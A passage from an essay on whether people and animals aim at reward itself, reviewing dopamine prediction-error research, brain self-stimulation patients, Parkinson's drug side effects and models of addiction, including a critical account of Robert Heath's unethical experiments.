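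The faces are imperfect evidence of pleasure. A rat can still make them after surgeons have disconnected most of its forebrain, so they may be closer to reflexes than to feelings. But anyone who equates dopamine with pleasure has to explain why rats that have lost almost all their dopamine stop eating but still make the same faces.

Wanting also differs from learning in that it should affect what an animal does immediately. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that brief dopamine signals influence an animal's response to a cue directly, as well as through what it learns. This seems to conflict with the experiment in which altering dopamine at the time of the stimulus didn't change mice's choices. The two findings could be compatible if dopamine affects how vigorously an animal responds to a cue more than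 which of two options it chooses.

Given this distinction, Olds and Milner's result does not prove that the current feels good. A rat may press the lever because the current makes the lever attractive. Similarly, someone who pursued only pleasure might have no reason to maximise their dopamine.

### A lever that meant salt

In 2013 Mike Robinson (not Terry Robinson) and Kent Berridge published an experiment that is hard to explain by stored values. Whenever one lever appeared, rats received a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth. They found it disgusting and soon learned to keep away from the lever. Another lever appeared before squirts of sugar water, and they approached that one.

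The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies short of salt, a state none of them had experienced before. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, much as they did with the sugar lever. They had not yet tasted any salt in this new state.

Suppose the salt lever had a stored value of −10. A model-free learner could change that value only after another prediction error, which would require it to see the lever, taste the salt and find it better than expected. With a learning rate of 0.5 and salt now worth +10, the first taste would raise the value to 0, and the rat would begin to approach on later trials. The real rats approached at the first opportunity, even though all their experience with the lever had been bad.

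On a model-based account, the lever makes the rat expect salt in particular, and the rat then works out what salt is worth to it now. The rats that had been ill lost interest in a cue for sugar pellets in the same way, but they had felt ill after eating the pellets. The salt-deprived rats had never found strong salt pleasant, so they couldn't work out from memory that they would like it. The account therefore needs a reward function that already includes the state of the body and gives salt a high value when the body lacks it. Evolution could well have supplied one, since land animals can't survive without salt.

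In Berridge's own, simpler explanation, the body's need directly changes how attractive the cue is, without any planning. This fits the nibbling better, because chewing the lever did nothing to produce salt, so a sensible planner would have had no reason to do it. But the need made the salt lever attractive, so even this process must use information about which lever goes with which taste. On either account, a single stored number for each cue is not enough to explain the behaviour.

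Robinson and Berridge's experiment shows that past reward can be a poor guide to what an animal will pursue. An observer who knew every reward signal the lever had produced would have expected the rats to run away from it. The experiment doesn't prove that dopamine caused the change, because Robinson and Berridge didn't switch dopamine on or off.

### From rodents to people

The teaching effect of dopamine appears in monkeys as well as rodents. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes monkeys that saw two pictures, each followed by juice. After one of the pictures, the experimenters also activated the monkeys' dopamine neurons. Those neurons came to respond more strongly to that picture, and over 20 to 25 repetitions the monkeys came to prefer it. Since mice, rats and monkeys all learn this way, people probably do too.

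It is less clear how much of human learning works like this. Experimenters usually keep their animals hungry or thirsty, confine them to a box and give them very little to do. The light also activates a somewhat random collection of neurons, often for much longer than they would naturally fire. These experiments can therefore more easily show what dopamine can do than what it usually does. A person's day also includes promises, arguments and advice, and the experiments contain nothing like them.

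For the aim claim, the most important difference between rats and people is that nobody can explain the lever to a rat beforehand. Byrnes's father could hear an accurate description of a wireheading device and refuse to touch it. A rat discovers the device only by using it, and by then the stimulation has already begun to change its behaviour. So experiments in which rats work for dopamine give us reason to expect people would find such a device hard to give up, but almost no reason to think people want one now.

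## Dopamine measurements and drug experiments in people

To find out whether people learn from prediction errors as rats do, researchers scan healthy volunteers, give them drugs that act on dopamine, or take measurements from patients who are already having brain surgery. They use these methods because they can't make a volunteer's dopamine neurons sensitive to light, as they can with rats.

### What each method measures

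Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner detects changes in blood oxygen, which rises and falls slowly after neurons have been active. It can cover the whole brain every few seconds, but it doesn't measure dopamine. Corlett, Mollick and Kober (2022), in *Meta-analysis of human prediction error for incentives, perception, cognition, and action*, add that the signal probably reflects the input a region receives more than the firing of its own neurons. If a volunteer's striatum responds to an unexpected win, dopamine may have caused the response, but so may any other input to the striatum.

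Surgery allows more direct measurements. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant an electrode to treat an illness such as Parkinson's disease. Some patients agree to play a short game during the operation while researchers record from a temporary electrode. *A computational approach to "free will" constrained by the games we play* describes a 2009 study in which Kareem Zaghloul and colleagues recorded from Parkinson's patients during a gambling game. Neurons in the substantia nigra changed their firing rate as expected if they signalled prediction errors. Researchers call these cells "putative" dopamine neurons because the electrode detects firing but can't identify the chemical a neuron releases.

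Voltammetry measures dopamine itself. Researchers rapidly vary the voltage on a thin carbon fibre and estimate the nearby dopamine concentration from the resulting current. *Sub-Second Dopamine Detection in Human Striatum* (Kishida, Sandberg and colleagues, 2011) showed that this was feasible in one patient's caudate nucleus, part of the striatum. The fibre samples only one tiny spot, which must lie along a route that the surgeon has a medical reason to take.

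### Drugs that raise or block dopamine

None of these measurements shows whether dopamine changes what people learn. *Dopamine-dependent prediction errors underpin reward-seeking behaviour in humans* (Pessiglione, Seymour and colleagues, 2006) tested this by giving 39 healthy people either a drug or a placebo. Thirteen took the placebo in an initial experiment. In a second, double-blind experiment, 13 took L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, and 13 took haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors.

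The volunteers chose between two unfamiliar symbols on each trial. In one pair, the better symbol won £1 on 80 per cent of trials and the worse one on 20 per cent. In another pair, the worse symbol lost £1 on 80 per cent of trials and the better one on 20 per cent. A third pair involved no money. The volunteers had to find the better symbols by trial and error. They believed they would keep their winnings, although everybody left with the same payment.

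People on L-DOPA won an average of £66.70, against £61.00 for people on haloperidol. Their losses did not differ reliably, at £26.70 and £28.90. The striatal response to prediction errors was also larger on L-DOPA, again only for gains. Pessiglione and colleagues used the size of this response to estimate the effective value of a £1 win in each group. They set it at £1.00 for the placebo group and got £1.29 for L-DOPA and £0.71 for haloperidol.

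These figures can explain the difference in winnings. A learner who averages past outcomes eventually values the better symbol at 0.8 times the effective reward and the worse one at 0.2 times. The gap between the two values is 0.6 × 1.29 = 0.77 on L-DOPA and 0.6 × 0.71 = 0.43 on haloperidol. In the model, people choose the better symbol more reliably when this gap is wider. With these numbers, the model reproduced the choices of both groups.

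The choices alone could be explained equally well by L-DOPA making people more consistent in picking whichever symbol they already preferred, with no effect on the reward signal, but greater consistency should also have reduced their losses. It is less clear which drug was responsible, because Pessiglione and colleagues compared winnings between the two drug groups and not with placebo. L-DOPA may have raised winnings, haloperidol may have lowered them, or both.

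*Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males* reports a later experiment that weakens the result. In it, 31 men took placebo, L-DOPA and haloperidol on different occasions. There was little credible evidence that L-DOPA improved learning from gains compared with haloperidol, or that the drugs altered prediction errors in the brain. Both drugs lowered the amount of evidence the men needed before choosing. Low doses of haloperidol may increase dopamine release by blocking the receptors through which dopamine neurons inhibit their own activity. Pessiglione's volunteers took half as much haloperidol as these men, so it is unclear whether the drug reduced dopamine transmission in either group.

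Other experiments also found no effect. In *Pharmacological Dopamine Manipulation Does Not Alter Reward-Based Improvements in Memory Retention*, reward helped people retain a movement they had learned, but neither L-DOPA nor haloperidol changed how much it helped. *Levodopa does not affect expression of reinforcement learning in older adults* tested people's choices in a separate phase without feedback, and levodopa (L-DOPA) made no difference. That would make sense if dopamine affects learning more than the use of what one has learned, but finding no effect is weak evidence for any particular explanation. The causal evidence is therefore much less secure in people than in rats.

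### Wins that might have been bigger

The first large set of dopamine measurements in people did not show the expected signal. *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals* (Kishida, Saez and colleagues, 2016) reports measurements from 17 patients with Parkinson's disease, taken during surgery. In each round of a game, patients bet some fraction of their money on a market, then gained or lost in proportion to their bet when the price rose or fell.

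Striatal dopamine followed a combination of reward prediction errors and *counterfactual* errors, which measure how much better or worse the outcome could have been. Suppose a patient has $100, bets half of it and expects to break even. The price rises by 10 per cent, so he wins $5, but he would have won $10 by betting everything. His reward prediction error is +5, and he has missed a further $5. If dopamine reflected the prediction error minus the missed winnings, it would not change. If he had bet only $10, he would have won $1 and missed $9, and his dopamine would fall after a win. This subtraction is only an illustration, because Kishida and colleagues did not know how dopamine combines the two errors.

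A simple model-free learner updates only the value of the action it took. A signal that includes missed winnings also requires information about what another bet would have paid, which the market price provided. Kishida and colleagues suggested that dopamine neurons might normally work this way, which nobody had tested in animals, or that an unidentified type of dopamine neuron might carry the error based on missed winnings. The patients had Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, so their signals may have been unusual.

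*An efficiency framework for valence processing systems inspired by soft cross-wiring*, by some of the same researchers, proposed instead that the counterfactual part comes from a partner system that predicts unpleasant events and usually moves in the opposite direction to the reward system. *Sub-second fluctuations in extracellular dopamine encode reward and punishment prediction errors* (Sands, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) then looked for separate reward and punishment signals in three patients with essential tremor, a condition that probably doesn't involve the dopamine system. The patients chose between options that could win or lose money.

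Sands and colleagues first assumed that each patient kept a single running value for each option. Under this model, dopamine levels differed between good and bad surprises on trials with gains, but not on trials with losses. The researchers then assumed that each patient had separate expectations about gains and losses. Under this second model, dopamine levels differed between better-than-expected and worse-than-expected gains after about 200 to 300 milliseconds. Between 400 and 600 milliseconds, they were higher when a loss was smaller than expected than when it was larger. The second model also better explained the choices of 42 healthy adults who did the task without surgery.

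Sands and colleagues analysed more than 1,100 prediction errors from three patients. That may be enough to describe those patients, but errors from the same brain are not independent evidence about people in general, so the result needs testing in more patients.

More recent work has studied social exchange. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. *Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra track social context* reports voltammetry from Parkinson's patients who received offers from people and from computers. The patients rejected more of the offers from people, and their overall dopamine level was higher when the offers came from people. In both cases, dopamine rose and fell with changes in value from one offer to the next, much like a prediction error. Serotonin followed the value of the current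 offer.

*Single neurons in the human substantia nigra encode social learning signals*, a September 2026 preprint by Davis, Perl and colleagues, reports recordings from single neurons during a similar game. Two members of Kishida's 2016 team co-wrote it. Activity in putative dopamine neurons reflected whether an offer was better or worse than the norm the patient had come to expect, and did so more strongly when the other player appeared to be human. Neurons in the neighbouring globus pallidus showed no significant effect.

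A patient who rejects an unfair offer gives up money, so he isn't maximising the reward experimenters normally count. If his dopamine neurons respond to fairness as well as money, his reward function may include both. But Davis and colleagues estimated each patient's expected norm by fitting a model to his choices, so the case for including fairness would be stronger if the same estimate also predicted his behaviour in a new situation.

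### Errors about things other than reward

Corlett and colleagues asked how far prediction errors in human brains are specific to reward. They combined 263 fMRI papers covering 6,454 healthy adults. Some papers concerned ordinary rewards and punishments, while others concerned unexpected sights and sounds or violations of beliefs unrelated to reward. They marked everything within 10 millimetres of each reported peak of activity, then looked for places where the papers agreed more often than expected by chance.

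All these kinds of error involved the striatum and the insula, a region folded beneath the surface of the cortex. Errors about reward and beliefs also involved the midbrain, where the dopamine neurons are. Perceptual errors also involved areas throughout the visual cortex, and errors about other people more often involved an area in the middle of the frontal lobe. People therefore seem to have some brain systems that handle many kinds of surprise and others that handle only one.

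The overlap could be less complete than it looks. This analysis would count activity in two groups of neurons a centimetre apart as overlapping, although the groups might do different jobs. Earlier researchers also often looked only at the striatum and midbrain, because the monkey recordings had led them to expect error signals there. Studies that examined the whole brain found these signals in many more places.

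Still, the result resembles the finding that rats' dopamine neurons respond to unexpected neutral cues. A response in someone's striatum does not by itself show that they received a reward.

Most human experiments also use money or points, which people have learned to value. Corlett and colleagues found that errors in predicting these outcomes involved some of the same parts of the striatum, midbrain and insula as errors in predicting primary rewards such as juice. This gives some reason to think that results with money apply to food. But juice more consistently involved the amygdala and the upper striatum, while money and points more consistently involved the lower striatum.

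### Happiness after a gamble

In *Discovering Dopamine's Role in Reward Prediction Error* (Gadye, 2021), Ray Dolan, a psychiatrist who worked on Pessiglione's experiment, says that surprises that release dopamine help people learn and also affect how happy they are. If he is right, the teaching signal and felt pleasure might be closely connected.

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, gave 26 people £20 each and scanned them while they made 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the volunteers moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. On average, their money grew to £28.51, while their happiness went from 60 to 54 on a scale of 0 to 100, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

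The ratings rose and fell a good deal in between, and this equation accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in an average person's ratings:

$$\text{Happiness}_t = w_0 + w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}CR_j + w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}EV_j + w_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}RPE_j$$

Here $w_0$ is the person's baseline, and the other weights measure how much each kind of event matters. $CR_j$ is the certain reward if she took it on trial $j$. If she gambled instead, $EV_j$ is the average payout of the gamble and $RPE_j$ is the actual payout minus that average. $\gamma$ measures forgetting, not impatience about the future. Its average value was 0.61, so a win five trials ago had $0.61^5$, or about 8 per cent, of the effect of a win on the current trial.

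All the weights were positive on average, and the weight for prediction errors was larger than the weight for expected value. Suppose that $w_2$ is 4 points of happiness per pound and $w_3$ is 8. Ann takes a gamble that pays £1 or £5, and gets £1. The average payout is £3, so her prediction error is −2, and the gamble changes her happiness by

$$(4 \times 3) + (8 \times -2) = -4$$

Ben takes a gamble that wins 50p or loses £2.50, and wins 50p. His average payout was −£1, so his prediction error is 1.5:

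$$(4 \times -1) + (8 \times 1.5) = 8$$

Ann received twice as much as Ben and is less happy than before, while he is happier.

Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern when they displayed people's total earnings throughout, so it wasn't caused by volunteers losing track of their money. It also appeared among 18,420 people who played an unpaid version for points on their phones. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), a preregistered replication by another group, mostly confirmed the original results, according to FORRT's entry in a database of replications, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*.

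Under this equation, a person who expects less gets more happiness from a given outcome but is less happy while she waits for it. If her expectations are accurate, her prediction errors average zero, and with these weights each extra pound of expected payout adds 4 points of happiness. She should therefore choose the gamble with the higher average payout whether she wants money or happiness, so we can't tell from her choice which she wants.

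Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, came closer to separating the two. In their task, the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability, and people had to learn only the probability. Their happiness followed errors in predicting the probability but not the amount of reward, although the amount did affect their choices. So people took account of something that had little effect on their happiness during the game. A hedonist could reply that they wanted the money for later pleasures, but can't easily claim that they were playing for momentary happiness.

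These experiments also do not show that dopamine produced the happiness. In the 2014 experiment, activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum that includes the nucleus accumbens, predicted later happiness ratings. But when Rutledge and colleagues tested whether this activity accounted for the effect of past events on happiness, the result was not significant. They suggested that the connection might appear only when people have to learn from prediction errors, which their gambling task did not require.

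### Wanting and liking under drugs

Liggins, Pihl and colleagues (2012), in *The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood*, gave healthy volunteers a placebo or one of two doses of L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine, and neither dose changed their positive mood. Pessiglione's volunteers also reported no change in mood on L-DOPA or haloperidol. These results are evidence against the idea that dopamine is pleasure, because raising it should then make people feel good. The doses may have been too small, but Pessiglione's L-DOPA group took the same amount as Liggins's lower dose, and if that amount improved their learning, it did so without making them feel better.

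Berridge and Robinson found that dopamine affects wanting more than liking in rats. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a review from Berridge's side of the debate, reports a similar separation in people who took amphetamine or L-DOPA. The size of the dopamine surge in the nucleus accumbens correlated with how much they wanted more of the drug, but only weakly with how much they liked it. These are correlations. Amphetamine also raises other neurotransmitters, as Liggins and colleagues point out, so the L-DOPA results are more useful for working out what dopamine does.

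Dopamine may still affect feelings about particular events. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* describes a later experiment by Rutledge's group in which a drug that raised dopamine strengthened the effect of prediction errors on happiness. This finding is compatible with Liggins's result if dopamine changes how strongly people react to good and bad news without changing their general mood. But the finding suggests that wanting and liking are not completely independent.

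Dopamine may also change how much pleasure people expect. *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans* describes an experiment in which volunteers estimated how much they would enjoy various future events before and after imagining them under the influence of L-DOPA. The drug raised their estimates. Someone who planned a holiday while on the drug might choose it for the pleasure she expected and enjoy it no more than she otherwise would have. She would be aiming at pleasure, but dopamine would have made her worse at predicting it.

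Experiments on pain also separate feeling from choice. *Evidence for dopaminergic involvement in endogenous modulation of pain relief* reports a task in which one option relieved pain 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. Volunteers took levodopa, a placebo, or naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors. Both drugs made them choose the better option less often. Going by the relief they reported, levodopa should have made them choose it more consistently and naltrexone should have made no difference. Even when the aim is relief, people's choices evidently don't depend only on how much relief they feel.

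Volunteers in these experiments never had to choose between the money, points or relief and the brain signal these produced. People in a double-blind experiment also don't know which drug they have taken, so they can't be trying to bring about its effects. An experimenter could tell them afterwards what the drug had done to their dopamine, and ask how much of their winnings they would pay to take it again. Someone who wanted the signal for its own sake should be willing to pay even if the drug hadn't improved her mood or helped her win.

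## Clinical cases: brain electrodes, Parkinson's medication and addiction

Some patients have controlled the current to electrodes in their own brains. Their cases are a rough test of Byrnes's prediction that a large artificial reward is harder to refuse once someone has tried it. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, rats may press a lever to get such a current for 24 hours or more, until they drop from exhaustion. Unlike rats, patients can say what the current feels like and whether they wish they could stop.

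### Heath's patient B-19

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began putting electrodes into psychiatric patients' brains in 1950. His best-known patient, B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and chronic suicidal depression. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (1972) describes how Moan and Heath used electrical stimulation to try to make him heterosexual.

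Heath placed electrodes in several parts of B-19's brain, including the septal area, where Olds and Milner had stimulated their rats. For limited periods, B-19 could stimulate different regions himself by pressing buttons on a device. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* reports that he stimulated the septal area 1,200 times in one three-hour period, or about once every nine seconds. On two other occasions he did so 1,500 and 900 times. He protested whenever the staff took the device away. Heath wrote that B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and Moan and Heath also mention euphoria, relaxation and confidence.

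The experiment was unethical even apart from its aim. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, so he may not have felt free to refuse. Heath later paid a prostitute $50 to have sex with B-19 while wires ran from his head to recording equipment in the next room. In a 1963 experiment, Heath's group gave another man a lever and a button connected to electrodes the researchers had labelled "rewarding" or "aversive", and kept changing which electrode each control activated. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* treats this as a clear example of mind control.

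Heath's evidence is also poor. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused him of working without proper controls and of interpreting the data to fit what he wanted to find. A later review of Heath's work questioned his claim that B-19 stayed heterosexual after the experiment. The Independent's *The man who fried gay people's brains* reports that Heath tested a "brainwashing" drug on a prisoner for the CIA and denied it for decades, which is a reason not to rely on his word alone. The button-press counts are harder to misinterpret than B-19's feelings, and he favoured the septal button over others, so he probably wasn't pressing just to pass the time.

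Other doctors later stimulated the septal area to treat pain. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* reports that one of them, Gol, controlled pain in only one of six patients. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* lists comfort, well-being and relaxation among the sensations from these treatments, but also flushing and nausea. So septal stimulation may well be pleasant, but few of these patients seem to have found it blissful.

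Kent Berridge and the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach doubt that B-19's electrode gave him much pleasure. They point out that Heath described the pleasure himself and never quoted B-19 as saying that the current felt good. The current also made B-19 want sex more, just as it made him want to press the button, whereas an intense pleasure might have replaced sex. Berridge and Kringelbach think that most so-called pleasure electrodes produced wanting without much liking. Their argument makes B-19's pleasure doubtful but doesn't rule it out, because doctors often paraphrase their patients and Heath did say that B-19 reported pleasure.

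A high rate of pressing the button doesn't show that someone enjoys it. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* reports on two patients and concludes that people will stimulate parts of their brains at high rates for reasons other than pleasure. José Delgado, another pioneer of brain implants, gives an example in *Physical Control of the Mind*. For seventeen weeks, a man with narcolepsy, which causes sudden attacks of sleep, carried a stimulator that counted his presses. He most often pressed the button that stimulated a point in the septal region. It made him feel "good", as if he were approaching an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, which gave him a medical reason to press it.

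### A patient who asked others to take the stimulator away

The clearest case of compulsive self-stimulation was an unintended result of treatment for chronic pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode on the right side of her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. She could adjust the current herself.

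Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report at length. Soon after the operation, the patient noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations. These were strongest when she left it running at 75 per cent of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength, though the bursts never brought her to orgasm. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. She kept using it despite several episodes of a dangerously fast heartbeat. Portenoy and colleagues found that the left side of her body became weak and numb during stimulation.

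At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but after a short break she would demand it back. In the last two years that the report covers, she also had frequent attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive.

This woman comes close to meeting Turner's test for a reward optimiser, because she chose erotic sensations without sex over her family, her health and nearly everything else. But she didn't consistently choose them. When she asked someone to take the device away, she was acting on a desire to use it less. A hedonist could say that she was seeking more pleasure in the long run, because she expected to be happier without the device. But she may equally have wanted to look after her children whether or not it made her happier.

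It is also unclear what signal she was producing. Her electrode was in a part of the thalamus that relays sensations from the body, not in the midbrain or the nucleus accumbens. She may have been pursuing a sensation, as people do when they scratch an itch, and her dopamine neurons may have reinforced the habit as they would any other.

### Asking to be a little happier

More recent patients have had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens itself, closer to the reward signal. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old German man whose electrodes treated severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. When he needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked the man to rate his feelings from 1 to 10.

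At 1 volt he rated his happiness at about 2 and his anxiety at 8. At 2 volts his happiness was 3 and his anxiety 6. At 4 volts he broke into a huge smile, rated his happiness at 10 and said he felt no anxiety. He compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts he found it "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, which left him at a roughly normal level of both. The next day he asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be "a little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, partly because a permanently elated person might not be able to enjoy good events. The man gave in and went home, but he soon stopped coming to his check-ups.

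His ratings are strong evidence that stimulating the accumbens can feel good. He asked for more only after he had tried it, which fits Byrnes's prediction, but after years of severe anxiety he needed no special appetite for reward to want to feel better. He knew that 4 volts would take him to the top of the scale, yet he asked to be only a little happier. A pure maximiser of felt pleasure would have asked to stay at 4 volts.

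The same region can produce desires without noticeable pleasure. In 2008 the psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer and his colleagues stimulated it in patients with severe depression, who usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. One man noticed no change but remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen its cathedral. He decided to visit it and went the day after his operation. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again, which she had last enjoyed twelve years earlier. Neither of them asked for more current. If the electrode was producing a reward signal, it seems to have made them want other things rather than the signal itself.

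Differences in illness, voltage and the exact position of the electrode could explain why the German man felt elated and Schlaepfer's patients did not. We can't say which reaction is typical because there are so few such patients and nobody implants electrodes in healthy people to study this.

### Gambling on dopamine drugs

Many more people take drugs that act on the dopamine system. Doctors often treat Parkinson's disease with *dopamine agonists*, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients then start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex so much that it damages their lives. Doctors call these problems *impulse-control disorders*.

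In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and his colleagues published the largest early survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients. It covered 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* reports that the researchers interviewed patients chosen at random from those with scheduled visits. According to HealthDay (2010), 5.7 per cent of all the patients shopped compulsively, 5 per cent had a gambling problem, 4.3 per cent binged on food and 3.5 per cent had compulsive sexual behaviour. Altogether 13.6 per cent had at least one of these disorders.

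The rate was 17.1 per cent among patients on dopamine agonists and 6.9 per cent among the others, according to Penn Medicine. Weintraub and colleagues did not assign the drugs at random, so other differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap. Patients not on agonists may have been taking other dopamine drugs, such as L-DOPA, so 6.9 per cent may not be the rate without any medication.

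The interviews covered only current problems, so they missed people who had recovered or had not yet developed one. MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought* describes a later study of 411 patients, many taking agonists, in which about 45 per cent developed a disorder within five years.

Berridge and Kringelbach note that patients with these compulsions don't typically report intense pleasure from them. This suggests that the drugs increase wanting more than liking, but the drugs could also distort what the patients learn. Dopamine neurons pause when someone loses a bet. A drug that keeps stimulating the receptors may hide the pause, so that the loss teaches less than it should. Suppose that a slot machine gives a net win of £8 on one play in ten and loses £1 on the other nine. The average result of a play is

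$$(0.1 \times 8) - (0.9 \times 1) = -0.10$$

If the drug halves the effect of each loss, the patient learns instead that a play is worth

$$(0.1 \times 8) - (0.9 \times 0.5) = 0.35$$

He would keep playing a machine that takes his money, without enjoying it more than anyone else does.

On either explanation, the patient takes his pills for stiffness or tremor and ends up wanting to gamble. The pills already stimulate his dopamine receptors, so he isn't gambling to do that. A smaller group of patients take far more of their medication than they need, as an addict would, and they are more plausible examples of people who pursue the signal.

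### An error that never fades

Addiction affects far more people than either electrodes or Parkinson's drugs. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that it results from a fault in temporal-difference learning. Cocaine and some other drugs raise dopamine by acting on the brain directly, so Redish suggested that they produce a positive error however well the user predicts them. He wrote the error as

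$$\delta = \max\big(r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) + D,\; D\big)$$

Here $D$ is the dopamine surge that the drug produces by itself. Whatever the user expects, the error can't fall below $D$.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, a meal is worth 1 and $D$ is 0.4. The value of going to get a meal levels off at 1. Each dose of the drug adds at least 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the value of going to get the drug, so after 100 doses that value is at least 20. The user now prefers the drug even to ten meals, although no dose was ever that rewarding.

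The model gives a precise account of how someone can learn from reward signals to do something that brings him little reward. Whatever leads to the drug may become overwhelmingly attractive to him, even if he doesn't want the signals themselves.

However, the model also predicts that blocking will fail with addictive drugs. If cocaine always produces a positive error, a rat should learn about a new cue for cocaine even when an old cue already predicts it. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 and found that the old cue did block learning about the new one. Rats therefore seem to learn to expect cocaine, at least to some extent. If the drug's value grows with every dose, it is also hard to explain why heavy users ever cut down, unless some other process overrides that value.

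### Wanting more and liking less

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge offered a different explanation in 1993, which they call *incentive sensitisation*. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system over-react to the drug and to anything associated with it. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), they review the evidence and maintain that this over-reaction increases wanting without increasing liking.

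A woman who used cocaine for years and has now given it up might still feel a powerful urge to go in when she passes her former dealer's house, even though she no longer enjoyed the drug much by the end and doesn't expect to enjoy it again. According to incentive-sensitization theory, her dopamine system is over-reacting to a cue, and *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* states that such urges can last for years after someone stops using a drug. On Redish's account, the urge reflects an inflated prediction that she has learned dose by dose, while on Robinson and Berridge's, her predictions may be accurate and she wants the drug anyway.

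Other researchers think incentive sensitisation explains only part of addiction. In *Dopamine and Acetylcholine in the Striatum*, Dinckol, Wenger and colleagues (2026) also describe a nearly opposite view, that repeated drug use leaves people with too little dopamine activity, so that ordinary rewards no longer move them. They also describe evidence that drug-seeking can become a habit that continues even when its consequences are bad. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* argues that incentive sensitisation explains why the urge is strong but not why people fail to restrain it.

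Dinckol and colleagues also report that the rise in striatal dopamine after taking a drug goes along with feelings of euphoria, which challenges the view that dopamine is separate from pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach reply that drugs such as cocaine also release the brain's own opioids, which may produce the pleasure, and that people may mistake intense wanting for pleasure. Researchers can test the first explanation by blocking the opioids. The second is risky because, if a theorist can reclassify any report of pleasure as wanting, it is very hard for such reports to count as evidence against the theory.

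### Money instead of cocaine

Drug users respond to alternatives, even though both theories can make addiction sound irresistible. Carl Hart, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, recruited regular crack cocaine users who weren't seeking treatment and repeatedly let them choose between a dose of the drug and $5. They usually took a large dose but often gave up a small one for the money. Hart has said that when he raised the payment to $20, every user of crack or methamphetamine took the money.

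These volunteers were living on a hospital ward and knew they could use drugs again when they left, perhaps with the money they had earned. Still, someone unable to refuse cocaine would have taken it whether the alternative was $5 or $20.

Treatment programmes use the same principle over longer periods. Stephen Higgins and colleagues reported in 1994 on 40 people with cocaine dependence who all received counselling. Half also earned vouchers for goods whenever their urine contained no trace of cocaine. The voucher group was more likely to complete the 24 weeks of treatment (75 per cent against 40 per cent), and its average longest run of abstinence was about twelve weeks instead of six. The vouchers were worth much less than many of these people had already lost through cocaine. They may have worked because they came soon and reliably, while the other benefits of giving up were distant and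 uncertain.

Most people with an addiction eventually recover. Using a survey of some 43,000 American adults, Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) estimated that 84 per cent of people who become dependent on nicotine will at some point stop meeting the criteria for dependence. The figure was 91 per cent for alcohol, 97 per cent for cannabis and 99 per cent for cocaine. Half of those dependent on cocaine had recovered about five years after their dependence began, while for nicotine it took about 26 years. These estimates are probably too high, because the survey left out people who had died and many who were in prison. People could also count as recovered while still using the drug.

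This evidence counts strongly against the idea that addicts can't help taking drugs, but it doesn't show that stopping is easy. Suppose a man has ten urges to smoke each day and a 99 per cent chance of resisting each one. None of the urges is close to irresistible, but he can expect to give in about once every ten days. Robinson and Berridge's theory is compatible with both the vouchers and the recoveries, because it concerns how strongly a cue attracts someone, not whether he can do anything else. The vouchers and recoveries are harder to reconcile with Redish's model, which implies that the people who have used drugs longest should be the hardest to tempt away.

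### People who want the reward and people who don't

A person who buys heroin for the feeling is pursuing an effect in his own head, and he may give up his job and his friends for it. For such people the aim claim is at least partly true. This doesn't show that everyone else wants the same thing and merely lacks a way to get it, because the desire may have come only with use, as with Olds and Milner's rats.

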